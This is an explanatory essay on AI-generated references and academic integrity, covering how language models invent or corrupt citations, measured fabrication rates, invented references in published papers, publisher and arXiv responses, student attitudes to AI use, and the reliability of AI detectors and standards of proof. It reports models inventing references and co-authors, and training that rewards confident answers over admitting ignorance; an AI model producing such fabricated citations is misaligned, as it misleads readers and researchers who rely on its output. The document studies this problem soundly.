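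Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of twenty computing topics. The more often a paper had been cited, the more accurately the model reproduced its details, and beyond about 1,200 citations it reproduced them almost word for word. For less-cited papers, it was more likely to get the title and first author right than the journal and page numbers.

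A model that has retained only parts of several references can combine them into a false one. Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for papers on a method of ranking customers by their buying habits, and it returned a nonexistent article called "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making". Some of the authors' names, the start of the title and the journal name came from different genuine publications. Niimi adds that developers' later training can make this worse, because it rewards confident answers and penalises "I don't know".

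Asking a chatbot to reformat a correct reference list carries a similar risk. Reference management software rearranges stored details, but a chatbot writes every reference out again. It usually copies the details from the prompt correctly, but it can change them. If an entry reads "Ma, X., et al." and the new style requires every author, the chatbot is likely to invent plausible co-authors. Connecting the chatbot to a database does not fully solve the problem. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that it can still corrupt the records while processing them.

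*谁的锅？* ("Whose fault?"; Li and Mei, 2026) describes a commentary on the ageing brain whose writers had Microsoft Copilot turn their sources' PubMed IDs into formatted references and did not check the result. A PubMed ID is only a serial number in a medical database, so a tool that does not look it up can only guess the title. Most of the dozen or so references proved untraceable, and the journal, *PNAS*, retracted the commentary in July 2026.

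### Invented, altered and irrelevant references

Some bad references cite works that do not exist. Naddaf and Quill (2026) examine one in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a feature in *Nature*. It credits Schleider, Abel and Weisz with "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions", supposedly in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*. Schleider has published on single-session interventions, and the other two have written papers with Schleider. The page numbers are plausible for the volume. The DOI, an article's permanent identifier, begins like the journal's real ones but leads nowhere.

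Other references point to a real work but get its details wrong. The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac learned that a dentistry paper had cited him for a work he did not recognise. The title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021. The reference named *Nature* as the journal and gave a DOI that did not lead to the preprint, though a persistent reader could still have found it.

A reference can also be accurate in every detail and still not support the claim. *Nature*'s reporters checked by hand the 100 papers that a screening program had picked out as the most suspicious of more than 4,000, and found at least one invalid reference in 65 of them. A student who cited Naddaf and Quill for the claim that 65% of papers contain invented references would be citing a real article for something it does not report, and a marker would have to open the article to notice. The ethicist Mohammad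 Hosseini considers inaccurate, biased or incomplete AI citations a bigger problem than wholly invented ones. In *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), he told Retraction Watch that "we are far from being able to even detect them".

Ordinary copying leaves better evidence than an invented reference does. If a student copies a paragraph from a textbook, a marker who finds the book can compare the two and check whether the book supports its claims. An invented reference has no source to compare, so the marker has to search for the work and, if it can't be found, rule out a misspelt title or a journal that the databases do not cover.

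Invented references are among the easiest errors in AI text to detect, because a reader can check whether the cited work exists. *Scientific slop*, an article on AI in genomics, notes that invented legal citations are usually discovered because the law has a closed, indexed body of cases. A made-up link between a gene variant and a disease is harder to expose.

### How often models invent references

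In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for short literature reviews and checked all 636 references by hand. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) treats their results as the baseline for later studies. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues ran a much larger test for *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026). They removed one reference from each of 69 published passages and asked the models to supply it without searching the web. The table also includes Niimi's result and a 2025 experiment by Linardon and colleagues, which Naddaf and Quill describe.

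| Model and year of study | Task | Invented references |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, 2023 | Reviews of 42 topics | 55% |
| GPT-4, 2023 | Reviews of the same topics | 18% |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | Six reviews on mental disorders, 176 references | Nearly 20% |
| GPT-4.1, 2025 | Papers on 20 computing topics, 100 references | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2026 | Missing references in biomedical passages | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, 2026 | Missing references in biomedical passages | 10% of responses, or 21% of those with an answer |

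Claude Opus 4.8 has two figures because it declined to supply a reference about half the time. Declining is sensible when a model cannot give a reliable reference, but only one other model did so often.

Topaz and colleagues found an invented reference in 55% of responses across all 26 models, and in 35% of those from the five models released in 2026. These averages include small models that do very badly, such as Ministral 3B, with a rate of 98%. The task may also have been unusually hard, because fifty of the passages were originally published with an invented reference, and some of their claims may have had no good source.

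Even when models cited a real paper with a working identifier, they listed the authors correctly only 52% of the time. The incorrect lists usually had the real first author followed by invented co-authors. The most accurate model, Claude Opus 4.6, got every detail right in 55% of its responses.

Web search reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the links that ten search-equipped systems gave as sources. Depending on the system, between 3% and 13% of the links were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Most of those pages had probably never existed, though the archive is incomplete. The rate was 10.7% for the two systems that write long research reports and 4.8% for those that run a simple search. When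 Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program for checking links, the share of dead links fell below 1%.

The newest models almost never invent references when researchers repeat the older tests. Gubailovsky's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more") reports that two researchers, one at Stanford, tested twenty models released between mid-2024 and late 2026 with prompts from papers describing 50 well-known quirks of language models. Within days, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) carried the headline that invented references "may be a thing of the past".

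The rate of invented references has fallen from over half for GPT-3.5 in 2023 to almost zero for the best models on those tests in late 2026. Errors persist in older and smaller models, in answers from memory about little-cited works, and in lists of authors. A real reference may also fail to support the claim it is cited for, and most of these studies did not test for this.

### Invented references in published research

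In May 2026, *The Lancet* published an audit by Topaz's team that found 4,406 invented references in 2,810 of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. One paper in 2,828 contained an invented reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The Decoder notes that improvements in models take time to reach the literature, since papers typically appear 100 to 200 days after submission.

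The team checked 97 million references, so even a very low rate of false alarms would have produced more false alarms than real cases. Topaz told Lin (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* ("Is AI causing a crisis in biomedical research?"), that a language model did part of the screening and that independent human reviewers checked the results and found the system 91% accurate. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the team had not published enough detail about its methods.

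In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a much higher estimate of 146,932 invented references in 2025. They checked 111 million references from four collections of papers against bibliographic databases. Typing errors and gaps in the databases always leave some titles unmatched, so the researchers took the rate of unmatched titles before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the excess.

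Zhao and colleagues estimated that 8,140 invented references appeared in August 2025 alone in PubMed Central, the archive that Topaz's team audited. That is almost twice as many as the *Lancet* audit found in about three years. The methods explain at least part of the difference. The audit looked for invented titles paired with identifiers that led to unrelated papers, so it would have missed references without an identifier. Zhao and colleagues' method includes those, but it cannot show which references are invented, and it would also count references that failed to match for any other new reason.

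*Nature*'s estimate supports the view that the audit's count is low. If the 65 papers its reporters confirmed are typical of the roughly 4,000 in their sample, more than 110,000 publications from 2025 contain an invalid reference.

Researchers have confirmed individual cases of invented references in papers at computing conferences. The detection company GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and its staff confirmed 100 invented references in 53 of them, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026). Three to five reviewers had approved each of the 53 papers without catching them. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) used automatic matching and manual checks, and found about 300 papers with invented references among 17,842 from three language technology conferences. The share of papers affected rose from about 0.3% in 2024 to 2.6% in 2025.

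*Testing Our Foundations* (2026) illustrates why suspicious references need to be checked by hand. Of 464 in computing education papers, it confirmed only 30 as invented. At SIGCSE, the field's main conference, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

### What journals, conferences and arXiv do

Routine checks before publication miss most invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% get past the moderators of arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computing. They also found that 85% of the invented references in biology preprints remained in the versions published in journals.

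Some editors now screen submissions for invented references. For the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, GPTZero scanned more than 700,000 references and flagged 9,000, from about 1,000 manuscripts, for people to check. The organisers rejected every manuscript in which they confirmed an invented reference. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of invented references, and does not allow resubmission. The journal's publisher, Taylor & Francis, is generally more lenient. It returns a manuscript to the author and usually rejects it only if the bad references make up more than a small proportion or undermine the whole manuscript.

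In May 2026, arXiv announced that it would ban authors for one year if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output. Examples of such evidence include invented references and leftover chatbot remarks, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers (CERN Courier, 2026). After the ban, arXiv will take their papers only if a reputable venue has already accepted them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale. The high standard of evidence does protect authors who only get a date wrong.

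Publishers have done much less about papers already in print, and by February 2026 they had taken no action on more than 98% of those that the *Lancet* audit identified. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of two JAMA journals, want publishers to retract every such paper, partly to make authors more careful. Topaz and the ethicist David Resnik would retract a paper only when its invented references matter to its conclusions. Their approach seems better. In the audit, 91% of affected papers had only one or two invented references, and retracting a sound clinical trial over a bad reference in its introduction would deprive doctors of good evidence when a public correction would be enough.

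### Plagiarism, fabrication, negligence or poor work

"Plagiarism" is a poor description of an invented reference, because the writer attributes a claim to people who never made it. Those people may reasonably object. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) recounts that the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to the scholar Sarah Richardson in March 2026 about an invented citation involving her work. Richardson's complaint would be that she was credited with something she did not write, which is the opposite of a plagiarised author's complaint. Zhao and colleagues found that this false credit goes disproportionately to already prominent scholars.

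An invented reference can accompany plagiarism. If a writer takes a claim from Smith's paper but credits a nonexistent paper by Jones, Smith loses credit, just as she would if the writer gave no reference.

"Fabrication" is a better fit, and student rules such as UBC's already apply it to made-up literature. The US federal definition mentions only data and results, but Resnik and Hosseini (2026) argue in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* that the definition can still apply when citations function as data. If a review reports that nine of twelve trials favour a drug, but three of the nine do not exist, it contains made-up data, just as a study with invented patients does.

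Resnik and Hosseini concede that this idea is novel, "and perhaps even radical", and that those who wrote the definition were probably not thinking of AI. They reply that they are applying the rule's existing rationale to a new situation. Their argument is convincing for reviews and for studies that count citations, but it doesn't apply to background references in an opening paragraph.

Another objection is that misconduct requires a guilty state of mind. Renee Hoch of the publisher PLOS told Retraction Watch that the definition of misconduct includes an element of intent, so PLOS does not automatically treat invented references as misconduct. The US federal rule, however, covers recklessness, meaning indifference to a known risk, as well as deliberate lies. "Negligence" and "poor work" describe less serious faults than recklessness. A panel therefore has to ask what the writer knew and did,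 even after establishing that the source is made up.

A student who needs ten references, has found six, and asks a chatbot to make up four more is committing fabrication. The student knows that the works do not exist, and it makes no difference that a chatbot generated the titles.

A student who pastes in a chatbot's references without looking any of them up is at least negligent, and reckless if they knew that chatbots invent references. In May 2026, the *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted a paper by an American high-school student who had used AI to find and understand sources without verifying them. A school student may have a better excuse than a professor. Topaz thinks many published cases are "likely honest mistakes" by authors who did not verify the output. Such authors may honestly believe that the works exist, but they know they haven't checked.

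Topaz himself used an AI tool to polish a commentary and, because he knew the risk, checked all the references. The journal's editor still queried one, which the tool had invented. "I felt deeply embarrassed," Topaz told Fortune (2026). His check was poor work, but it would be harsh to call it anything worse. A check has to be capable of finding the error, and someone who only glanced through a list for familiar names would probably have accepted the article by Schleider, Abel and Weisz.

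The *PNAS* commentary's reference list began as IDs of real papers, according to its authors. Failing to check Copilot's output was negligent, but it was less serious than accepting a chatbot's choice of sources, because the authors could have repaired the damage by restoring the correct list. *PNAS* may have had less reason to be lenient because they had also used AI to generate a figure, which its rules forbid. Chris Graf of Springer Nature told Naddaf and Quill that the publisher corrects a paper when authors can document how a tool introduced the errors and show that the rest is reliable, so authors have a good reason to keep the original list.

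### Citing a work without reading it

A student who copies a chatbot's references without looking them up is citing works they have not read, even if all the works are real. Whether this deceives anyone depends on what a citation implies. A citation implies at least that the work exists and supports the claim, and readers often assume that the writer has consulted it. Writers use the phrase "as cited in" to show that they know a source only second-hand, which they would hardly need to do if citations implied nothing about reading.

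Some citations don't imply that the writer has read the source. A biologist who credits Darwin with the theory of natural selection is not claiming to have read *On the Origin of Species*, and nobody would feel deceived to learn that the biologist hadn't read it.

When a writer cites a study for a particular finding, such as how far a drug lowers blood pressure, readers rely on the writer to have confirmed that the study reports it. A writer who took both the figure and the reference from a chatbot without checking the study has misled them, even if both are correct. The deception is easier to prove if the study does not exist.

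Papers with invented references may also cite many real works that their writers never read. Zhao and colleagues found that the real references in these papers favoured prominent authors more than those in comparable papers did, which suggests that language models had recommended some of them. The writers may still have read these works, and an invented reference does not prove otherwise. An unread but real source does less harm to readers than an invented one, because they can open it and check the claim.

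## Where students draw the line

*Understanding the Generative AI Divide* (DeStefano, Hackney and Moskal, 2026) surveyed 3,164 students at the University of Central Florida. Having AI write a complete paper was cheating or plagiarism to 81% of them, compared with 29% for editing and 18% for brainstorming. These figures do not separate disclosed from undisclosed use, so they do not show whether students object to the AI's work itself or to passing it off as their own. Chan's survey mentions disclosure, but in a way that limits what it can show about AIgiarism.

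### Chan's survey and a later version of it

Chan recruited the 393 students from universities in Hong Kong by mass email. They were a convenience sample of whoever responded, so they may not represent Hong Kong's students in general. Their average age was 22, and most had little experience of generative AI. Chan posted the results as a preprint in 2023 and published them in a journal as *Students' perceptions of 'AI-giarism'* (2024).

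The students rated seven older offences, such as copying and using a ghostwriter, and eleven scenarios ranging from submitting a chatbot's answer to using no AI. A score of 1 meant they strongly disagreed that the act was an offence, and 5 meant they strongly agreed.

In 2025, Reeping, Calhoun and colleagues (2026) asked engineering undergraduates at the University of Cincinnati nearly the same questions. They presented the results to the American Society for Engineering Education as *Engineering Students' Perceptions of Plagiarism and "AI-giarism"*. They used a seven-point scale, so the table converts their averages to Chan's five-point scale.

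| Act | Chan, 393 students | Reeping and colleagues, 149 students (converted) |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a source word for word | 4.13 | 4.81 |
| Using a ghostwriter | 3.99 | 4.64 |
| Submitting copied AI output | 3.44 | 3.33 |
| Submitting AI output after checking facts, editing and adding references | 2.75 | 2.33 |
| Starting from AI-generated ideas, adding one's own and rewriting most sections | 2.55 | Not asked |
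| Having AI rephrase one's own writing | 2.35 | 1.94 |
| Having AI check grammar | 2.09 | 1.57 |
| Using neither AI nor the internet | 2.01 | 1.23 |

The most serious problem with Chan's questionnaire is that the student acknowledges using AI in the first eight of the eleven scenarios. The survey therefore does not measure attitudes to undisclosed use, although failing to acknowledge the AI's contribution is central to Chan's definition of AIgiarism. The score of 3.44 is for a student who copied a chatbot's answer and admitted it. Respondents would presumably judge the same act more harshly if the student had hidden it, but the survey cannot show how much more. Reeping and colleagues kept this wording, so their results have the same gap.

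A better survey would give each student one of four descriptions of the same essay, chosen at random. The descriptions would differ only in whether AI use was allowed and whether it was disclosed. Comparing the groups' answers would show how much students care about permission and how much about honesty.

Chan also asked students to rate the older acts as "plagiarism" but the AI scenarios as "academic misconduct", a broader category. A student who thinks that submitting one essay for two courses is dishonest, but isn't plagiarism, would have given it a low score. The gap between 3.99 for using a ghostwriter and 3.44 for copying AI output therefore does not show that students consider copying AI output less serious. The student in the AI scenario had also admitted to using the chatbot, which people who use ghostwriters rarely do.

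The score for working without AI or the internet is odd, because it is hard to see this as misconduct. At least half the students gave it a 1, so the others must have averaged about 3 or more. Some may have rated how acceptable it was instead of how wrong, and others may not have read the question.

Reeping and colleagues' results suggest that carelessness explains much of this. Their survey included two attention checks, and they discarded the 46 of 195 complete responses that failed. Among the remaining students, the score for using neither AI nor the internet was only 1.23. Careless answers tend to pull averages towards the middle of the scale, and every Cincinnati score except the one for copied AI output is further from the middle than Chan's. The two groups also differed in country, subject and year, so carelessness may not be the whole explanation. But it would be unwise to read much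 into the 2.09 that Chan's students gave to grammar checking, which is barely above the score for doing nothing wrong.

### What the answers can still show

Many students object to copied AI text even when the student discloses it. The median score in Chan's survey was 4, so at least half of respondents agreed that this was misconduct. They may have thought that a student who hands in a chatbot's answer has not done the assignment, even if the student admits it. They may also have assumed that the teacher had banned AI, since the scenario does not say whether it was allowed. Chan describes the result as "clear disapproval", which is too strong for an average less than half a point above neutral.

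Students also seem to give a lot of credit for editing. Chan's score fell from 3.44 to 2.75 when the student checked the chatbot's facts, edited the answer and added references. Further work made little difference. Combining AI text with the student's own writing scored 2.65, and rewriting most sections scored 2.55, a difference that could be due to chance. Many students may therefore not expect that universities such as Durham still apply their rules on generated text after a student has reworked it.

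Acknowledging the AI may also make students more forgiving of uncredited human sources. In Reeping and colleagues' study, students rated closely paraphrasing a source without acknowledgement 6.15 out of 7. They rated having AI paraphrase sources only 4.59 when the student acknowledged the AI but not the sources, even though the sources go uncredited in both cases. Perhaps some students thought naming the tool was enough, though the second scenario is also confusingly worded. This comparison is fairer than it would be in Chan's survey, because Reeping and colleagues describe both sets of questions as asking about plagiarism.

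In *AI and Academic Integrity*, Lund, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared AI use with older offences more directly by asking 277 students at US universities to rate both on one scale, from no misconduct to major misconduct. Of these students, 232 rated having ChatGPT write an entire paper as major misconduct, and 205 gave that rating to copying another student's sentences. Only 141 gave it to having ChatGPT write a paragraph, and 125 to having a classmate help write the paper. The students evidently considered a whole AI-written paper at least as serious as copying, but were more tolerant of a single AI-written paragraph.

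The order changed when the same students ranked five acts from worst to least bad. Nearly half (46%) said having ChatGPT write a paragraph was the worst, while 22% chose copying another student's sentences. Students' judgements therefore depend partly on how researchers ask the question.

The article also contradicts itself about Grammarly, a writing tool that corrects and rewrites text. It reports in one place that students most often rated using it as major misconduct, and in another that 60% did not consider it misconduct. This makes its figures on light editing of little use. The results for whole papers are more credible because they are similar to the 81% that DeStefano and colleagues found. However, 91% of Lund and colleagues' respondents were graduate students, who may be stricter than undergraduates.

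### Differences between groups of students

People who use AI tend to judge it less harshly. Reeping and colleagues divided their students into 65 current users, 60 who had tried AI and stopped, and 24 who said they had never used it for coursework. The paper's abstract describes current and former users as similar and those who had never used AI as stricter, but its results section describes former users as the strictest. In both accounts, current users were more lenient than students who had never used AI. Using AI may make people more comfortable with it, or people who already disapprove of it may avoid it.

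Newer students were stricter, even though they had had chatbots for most of secondary school. Those who started in 2025 gave disclosed, copied AI output an average of 4.94 out of 7, compared with 4.13 among those who started in 2022. For having AI rephrase one's own writing, the averages were 2.62 and 1.70. A table caption in the paper says that senior students were more conservative, but the paper's numbers show the reverse. Students may become more lenient as they face more deadlines and see what others do. However, the survey was taken at one time, so it cannot show whether students' views changed or the year groups differed from the start. Only 23 of the students had started in 2022.

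*Did Alice Do Wrong?* compared 262 students at the University of Toronto Scarborough with 48 at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea. In autumn 2024, the students read eight scenarios about Alice, a beginner who uses AI for a programming assignment. In one, she reads the AI's code, closes the window and writes her own. In another, she copies five lines into her program and adjusts them to fit. All eight scenarios leave out whether she told her instructor that she used AI.

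On a five-point scale, the Canadian students gave an average of 2.6 to the statement that Alice acted unethically, and the Korean students gave 1.78. The averages for the statement that she broke their university's rules were 2.81 and 1.80. The Canadians were stricter, but on average even they slightly disagreed with both statements. Both groups cared most about how much generated code she submitted, and much less about how well she understood it or when she used the AI.

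Neither university had a clear rule on AI for all courses, and the study describes their policies as functionally identical. It therefore attributes the difference to culture, suggesting that Canadians place more value on individual originality and Koreans are more likely to see knowledge as shared. But the study also describes South Korea as a culture that dislikes uncertainty, and cites research in which people from such cultures were more likely to consider AI use dishonest. That research would have predicted the opposite result. Since cultural differences could have explained either result, the study's finding gives little support to its cultural explanation.

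There are other possible explanations. The Korean group was small and came from data science courses, including one on the ethical and social impact of data, while the Canadians were taking introductory programming. People in different countries may also use rating scales differently, as the study warns. In the United States, Lund and colleagues found that 85% of international students and 86% of domestic students called an AI-written paper major misconduct. However, the international students had chosen American universities and may have adopted their standards.

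### How students justify their own use

It is easier to condemn an imaginary student than to give up a useful tool. Kim and colleagues asked students about what they themselves had done. The twenty undergraduates, whom they interviewed between December and May 2026, came from twelve US universities and all used AI for writing assignments at least sometimes. The students shared their chat logs, which the interviewers went through with them. Kim and colleagues identified 23 justifications and sorted them into six groups:

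- AI use has no victim, because a chatbot is not a person.
- The AI's contribution was minor, or no different from help that students may already use.
- The student supplied the ideas, instructions or source material.
- The student paraphrased, checked or selected from the output, or the output sounded like them.
- Everyone uses AI, lecturers don't care, or nobody will be caught.
- AI saves time, improves the writing or leads to a better grade.

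The most common justification was that the assignment was "busywork", with little to learn from it. Some assignments may be busywork, and lecturers would have good reason to drop them, but that doesn't justify letting a lecturer believe that the student did the work.

Students who say the ideas were their own have a better argument, if that is true, and their view seems to be common. *A Meta-synthesis of nursing students' experiences with generative artificial intelligence-assisted learning* found that most nursing students accepted AI help when the core thinking came from the student, but generally objected to copying AI output. However, students can define their contribution loosely. One of Kim and colleagues' interviewees had trained ChatGPT to imitate her style and was confident its answers would sound like her.

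Fifteen of the twenty students changed their reasoning or contradicted themselves during the interview. Some wanted credit as the author of AI text but denied responsibility for its faults, and one said that any plagiarism in it was the AI's doing. Others believed that paraphrasing made the work their own, yet ran it through an AI detector before submitting it. Chat logs showed that two students who thought it wrong to copy and paste AI text had done so without realising it.

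Others knew they were breaking a rule and thought doing so was wrong. One admitted using AI even when a teacher forbade it, and said, "I'm lying to them now, and that's wrong". Another wanted to obey a teacher's total ban but kept using AI, and complained that the ban only created "moral conflict". A third went against their own "moral compass" by copying and pasting a conclusion to save time.

These interviews covered only twenty students, all of whom used AI, so they cannot show how common each justification is. They also cannot show that the justifications led students to use AI. Some students said they had not thought about the ethics until the interviewer asked, so they may have been working out a defence as they spoke. The surveys call for caution too, because their respondents may also have had no settled opinion. Since students under-report their AI use, some may also give stricter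 answers than they believe.

Kim and colleagues recommend that universities explain the educational reasons for their AI rules. This could help students who misunderstand an assignment's purpose, but it would probably do less for those who accept the rules and break them under pressure. Knowing the rules may not be enough either. Lund and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in how seriously students took misconduct between those who knew their university's integrity policy and those who did not. However, 96% knew the policy, so very few students were in the group that did not.

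### Students and teachers

*Relying on LLMs* (2026) compared how 16 computing students used AI with what six instructors considered acceptable. The students' use broadly matched the instructors' norms for revising writing and suggesting ideas. It clearly conflicted with them for generating writing and solving programming quizzes, and partly conflicted for programming projects. These conflicts do not necessarily mean that students and teachers have different standards, since Kim and colleagues' interviews show that students sometimes do what they themselves consider wrong.

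Students and teachers may also explain cheating differently. Payne, Hackney and colleagues (2026) surveyed 538 students, 22 teaching assistants and six instructors in computing at Georgia Tech for *Same Rules, Mixed Messages*. The instructors most often mentioned pressure over grades and laziness. Students and teaching assistants more often mentioned poor time management and gaps in what students had learned before the course. Six instructors are too few to represent teachers in general, but the difference matters because a teacher who blames laziness may respond with stricter penalties, which will not help a student who cannot follow the course.

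Teachers disagree too. DeStefano and colleagues also surveyed 166 faculty members and found that 34% required students to cite or document AI use, 29% had no formal policy, 24% banned AI and 4% allowed it freely. If these figures are typical of the university, a student taking four courses will almost certainly encounter more than one policy. Some of the disagreement in the surveys may therefore come from students who have the same standards but were thinking of different teachers' rules.

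## Proving that a text came from AI

A lecturer who suspects plagiarism looks for the source. If a paragraph of the essay also appears in a textbook, a panel can compare the two. An essay from a chatbot usually has no source for the lecturer to find, because the chatbot composed it for that one request, in a chat that the student can delete. The lecturer has to infer where the essay came from, using the text itself, the student's drafts or the student's answers to questions.

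The Dutch Council of State, the court that hears students' final appeals against their universities, expects a university alleging plagiarism to identify what the student took. A master's student at Tilburg University had summarised his sources in footnotes and put quotation marks around the summaries, though the words were his own. The university called this plagiarism and told him to write a new thesis. Linthorst (2026), in *Student eist 20 duizend euro van Tilburg University* ("Student demands 20,000 euros from Tilburg University"), reports that the judges asked what exactly he had taken from someone else. The accusation failed, and he is now claiming 20,000 euros for a delay of almost a year. The judges' question would be little help in a case about a chatbot, because the university would have no original to show.

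### How often detectors are wrong

Many universities use AI detectors, which estimate from the text alone whether AI wrote it. Developers usually build a detector by training a program on large numbers of human and AI texts to tell them apart. Some detectors instead measure how easily a language model could have predicted each word, because models tend to choose more predictable words than people do. Both kinds give the text a score, and someone has to decide what score is high enough to flag it.

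A high threshold for flagging text protects honest writers but lets more AI text through. Turnitin, which sells a detector alongside its text-matching service, said in 2023 that it let about 15% of AI text go unflagged. It did so to keep its false-positive rate, the share of human-written documents it wrongly flags, below 1%.

The best commercial detectors can do better. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three of them and one open-source detector on texts of many kinds and lengths. Pangram, a commercial product, almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse. It was the only detector that could keep its false-positive rate to 0.5% or less without losing accuracy. The commercial detector that Wolfrath and colleagues ran on medical articles did less well, flagging up to 2.2% of those published in a single month before AI writing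 tools became popular. A lecturer therefore needs to know a particular product's error rate on the kind of writing that students submit.

Error rates also go out of date. A new chatbot may write in a way that existing detectors miss, so a detector tested in 2025 may catch a smaller share of the text produced by chatbots in late 2026. The false-positive rate should be more stable because it is measured on human writing, but it can change whenever the developer retrains the detector or moves the threshold.

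Second-language writers have had the most reason to worry about false positives. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of these essays as AI-written, though they were nearly always right about essays by American schoolchildren. Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to the smaller range of words that people tend to use in a second language, which makes their prose easier to predict.

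That figure describes the detectors of early 2023 and should not be applied to current ones. Later that year, Turnitin reported that among essays of at least 300 words, its detector wrongly flagged 1.4% of those by English learners and 1.3% of those by native speakers. Pangram's developers reported in 2024 that their detector had no bias against non-native writers. However, both companies were testing their own products. A university with many international students could easily run its own test, using only a few hundred essays that those students wrote under supervision.

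Agreement between several detectors is weaker evidence than it looks, because detectors respond to similar features of a text. An honest essay that one detector wrongly flags is therefore quite likely to be flagged by another. In the 2023 study, all seven detectors wrongly flagged 18 of the 91 essays. If their errors had been independent, all seven would have flagged about 3 at most.

Even a correct flag does not prove AIgiarism. A detector cannot show whether the tutor allowed AI or whether the student disclosed its use on the cover sheet. It may also flag an essay that a student wrote alone and then had a chatbot polish.

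### What a flag proves

The likelihood that a flagged essay is the work of AI depends on how many of the essays AI wrote, as well as on the detector's false-positive rate. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of human-written essays, a flagged essay is therefore not necessarily 95% likely to be the work of AI.

Suppose students submit 2,000 essays, of which AI wrote 400 (20%), and a detector flags 360 (90%) of the AI essays. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags 16 of the 1,600 human essays, so the probability that AI wrote a given flagged essay is 360 / (360 + 16), or 96%. With a false-positive rate of 5%, it flags 80 human essays, and the probability falls to 360 / (360 + 80), or 82%.

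If AI wrote only 5% of 2,000 essays, a detector that catches 90% of AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones would flag 90 of the 100 AI essays and 95 of the 1,900 human essays. More than half of the flagged students would have written their own work.

| Share of essays written by AI | False-positive rate | AI essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Probability that AI wrote a flagged essay |
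|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 360 | 16 | 96% |
| 20% | 5% | 360 | 80 | 82% |
| 5% | 1% | 90 | 19 | 83% |
| 5% | 5% | 90 | 95 | 49% |

A flag would have been very weak evidence against the second-language writers in the 2023 study. With a false-positive rate of 61% and AI writing 20% of the essays, the detector would flag 360 of 400 AI essays and 976 of 1,600 human ones. A flagged essay would have a 27% chance of being written by AI, hardly more than the 20% chance before the test.

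Nobody knows the true share of AI essays in a particular class. EenVandaag's *Grote groep studenten gebruikt AI voor scriptie* (2026) ("Large group of students uses AI for their thesis") reports research by the Dutch broadcaster RTL in which one in five students used AI in writing their thesis. That matches the 20% in the example only superficially. EenVandaag points out that a chatbot can check a student's work or write whole chapters, and only the students who had chapters written would belong among the 400. The share will also be higher if the lecturer runs the detector only on essays that already seemed suspicious.

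Small error rates also add up over a degree. If a student submits 40 pieces of work and each has a 1% chance of being falsely flagged, the chance of at least one false flag is about a third, assuming the errors are independent. If the errors instead fall mainly on students who write in a certain way, a few students will face repeated accusations and most will face none.

### Standards of proof

Whether 82% or 96% is enough depends on the standard of proof. Many British universities decide misconduct cases on the balance of probabilities, meaning a panel must think misconduct more likely than not. The US federal rule on research misconduct uses the same standard, which it calls a preponderance of the evidence. Some American universities require more, "clear and convincing" evidence. Dutch universities have to establish fraud beyond reasonable doubt. Lawyers who put a number on that standard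 usually choose 90% or more, though courts do not define it as a percentage.

A probability of 49% meets none of these standards. At 82%, a flag would satisfy the balance of probabilities, but a university that relied on flags alone would punish 80 innocent students along with 360 guilty ones. The 96% figure, which appears to meet even the Dutch standard, assumes that AI wrote 20% of the essays. If the true share is 5%, the figure drops to 83%, and the panel cannot know the true share.

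The calculation also gives the same result for every flagged student, including the 16 who wrote their own essays. A flag is a good reason to look for evidence, such as drafts, that would distinguish those 16 from the other 360, but it isn't enough on its own. Some universities seem to stop looking too soon. *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* (Wallace, 2026) reports that a final-year student at the University of Houston-Downtown received an F after being accused of submitting AI-generated work, then won an appeal.

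Dutch law requires near-certain proof of student fraud, even though the Council of State regards the penalties as educational and restorative. An appeal decision from Maastricht University (2026) cites earlier rulings in which the Council required proof beyond reasonable doubt for such sanctions. This standard is reasonable when a sanction can cost a student a year, but it makes universities' work harder. Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* suggests that the high standard may explain why relatively few AI cases had reached the court before summer 2026.

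### The Groningen bibliography

The Council of State decided three AI cases that summer. In the first, a marketing student at the University of Groningen admitted that the reference list of his master's thesis included works that did not exist. He said he had compiled the list himself and then asked ChatGPT to check and tidy it, and that ChatGPT had corrupted it. Everyone agreed that he had used ChatGPT, so the dispute was about what it had done.

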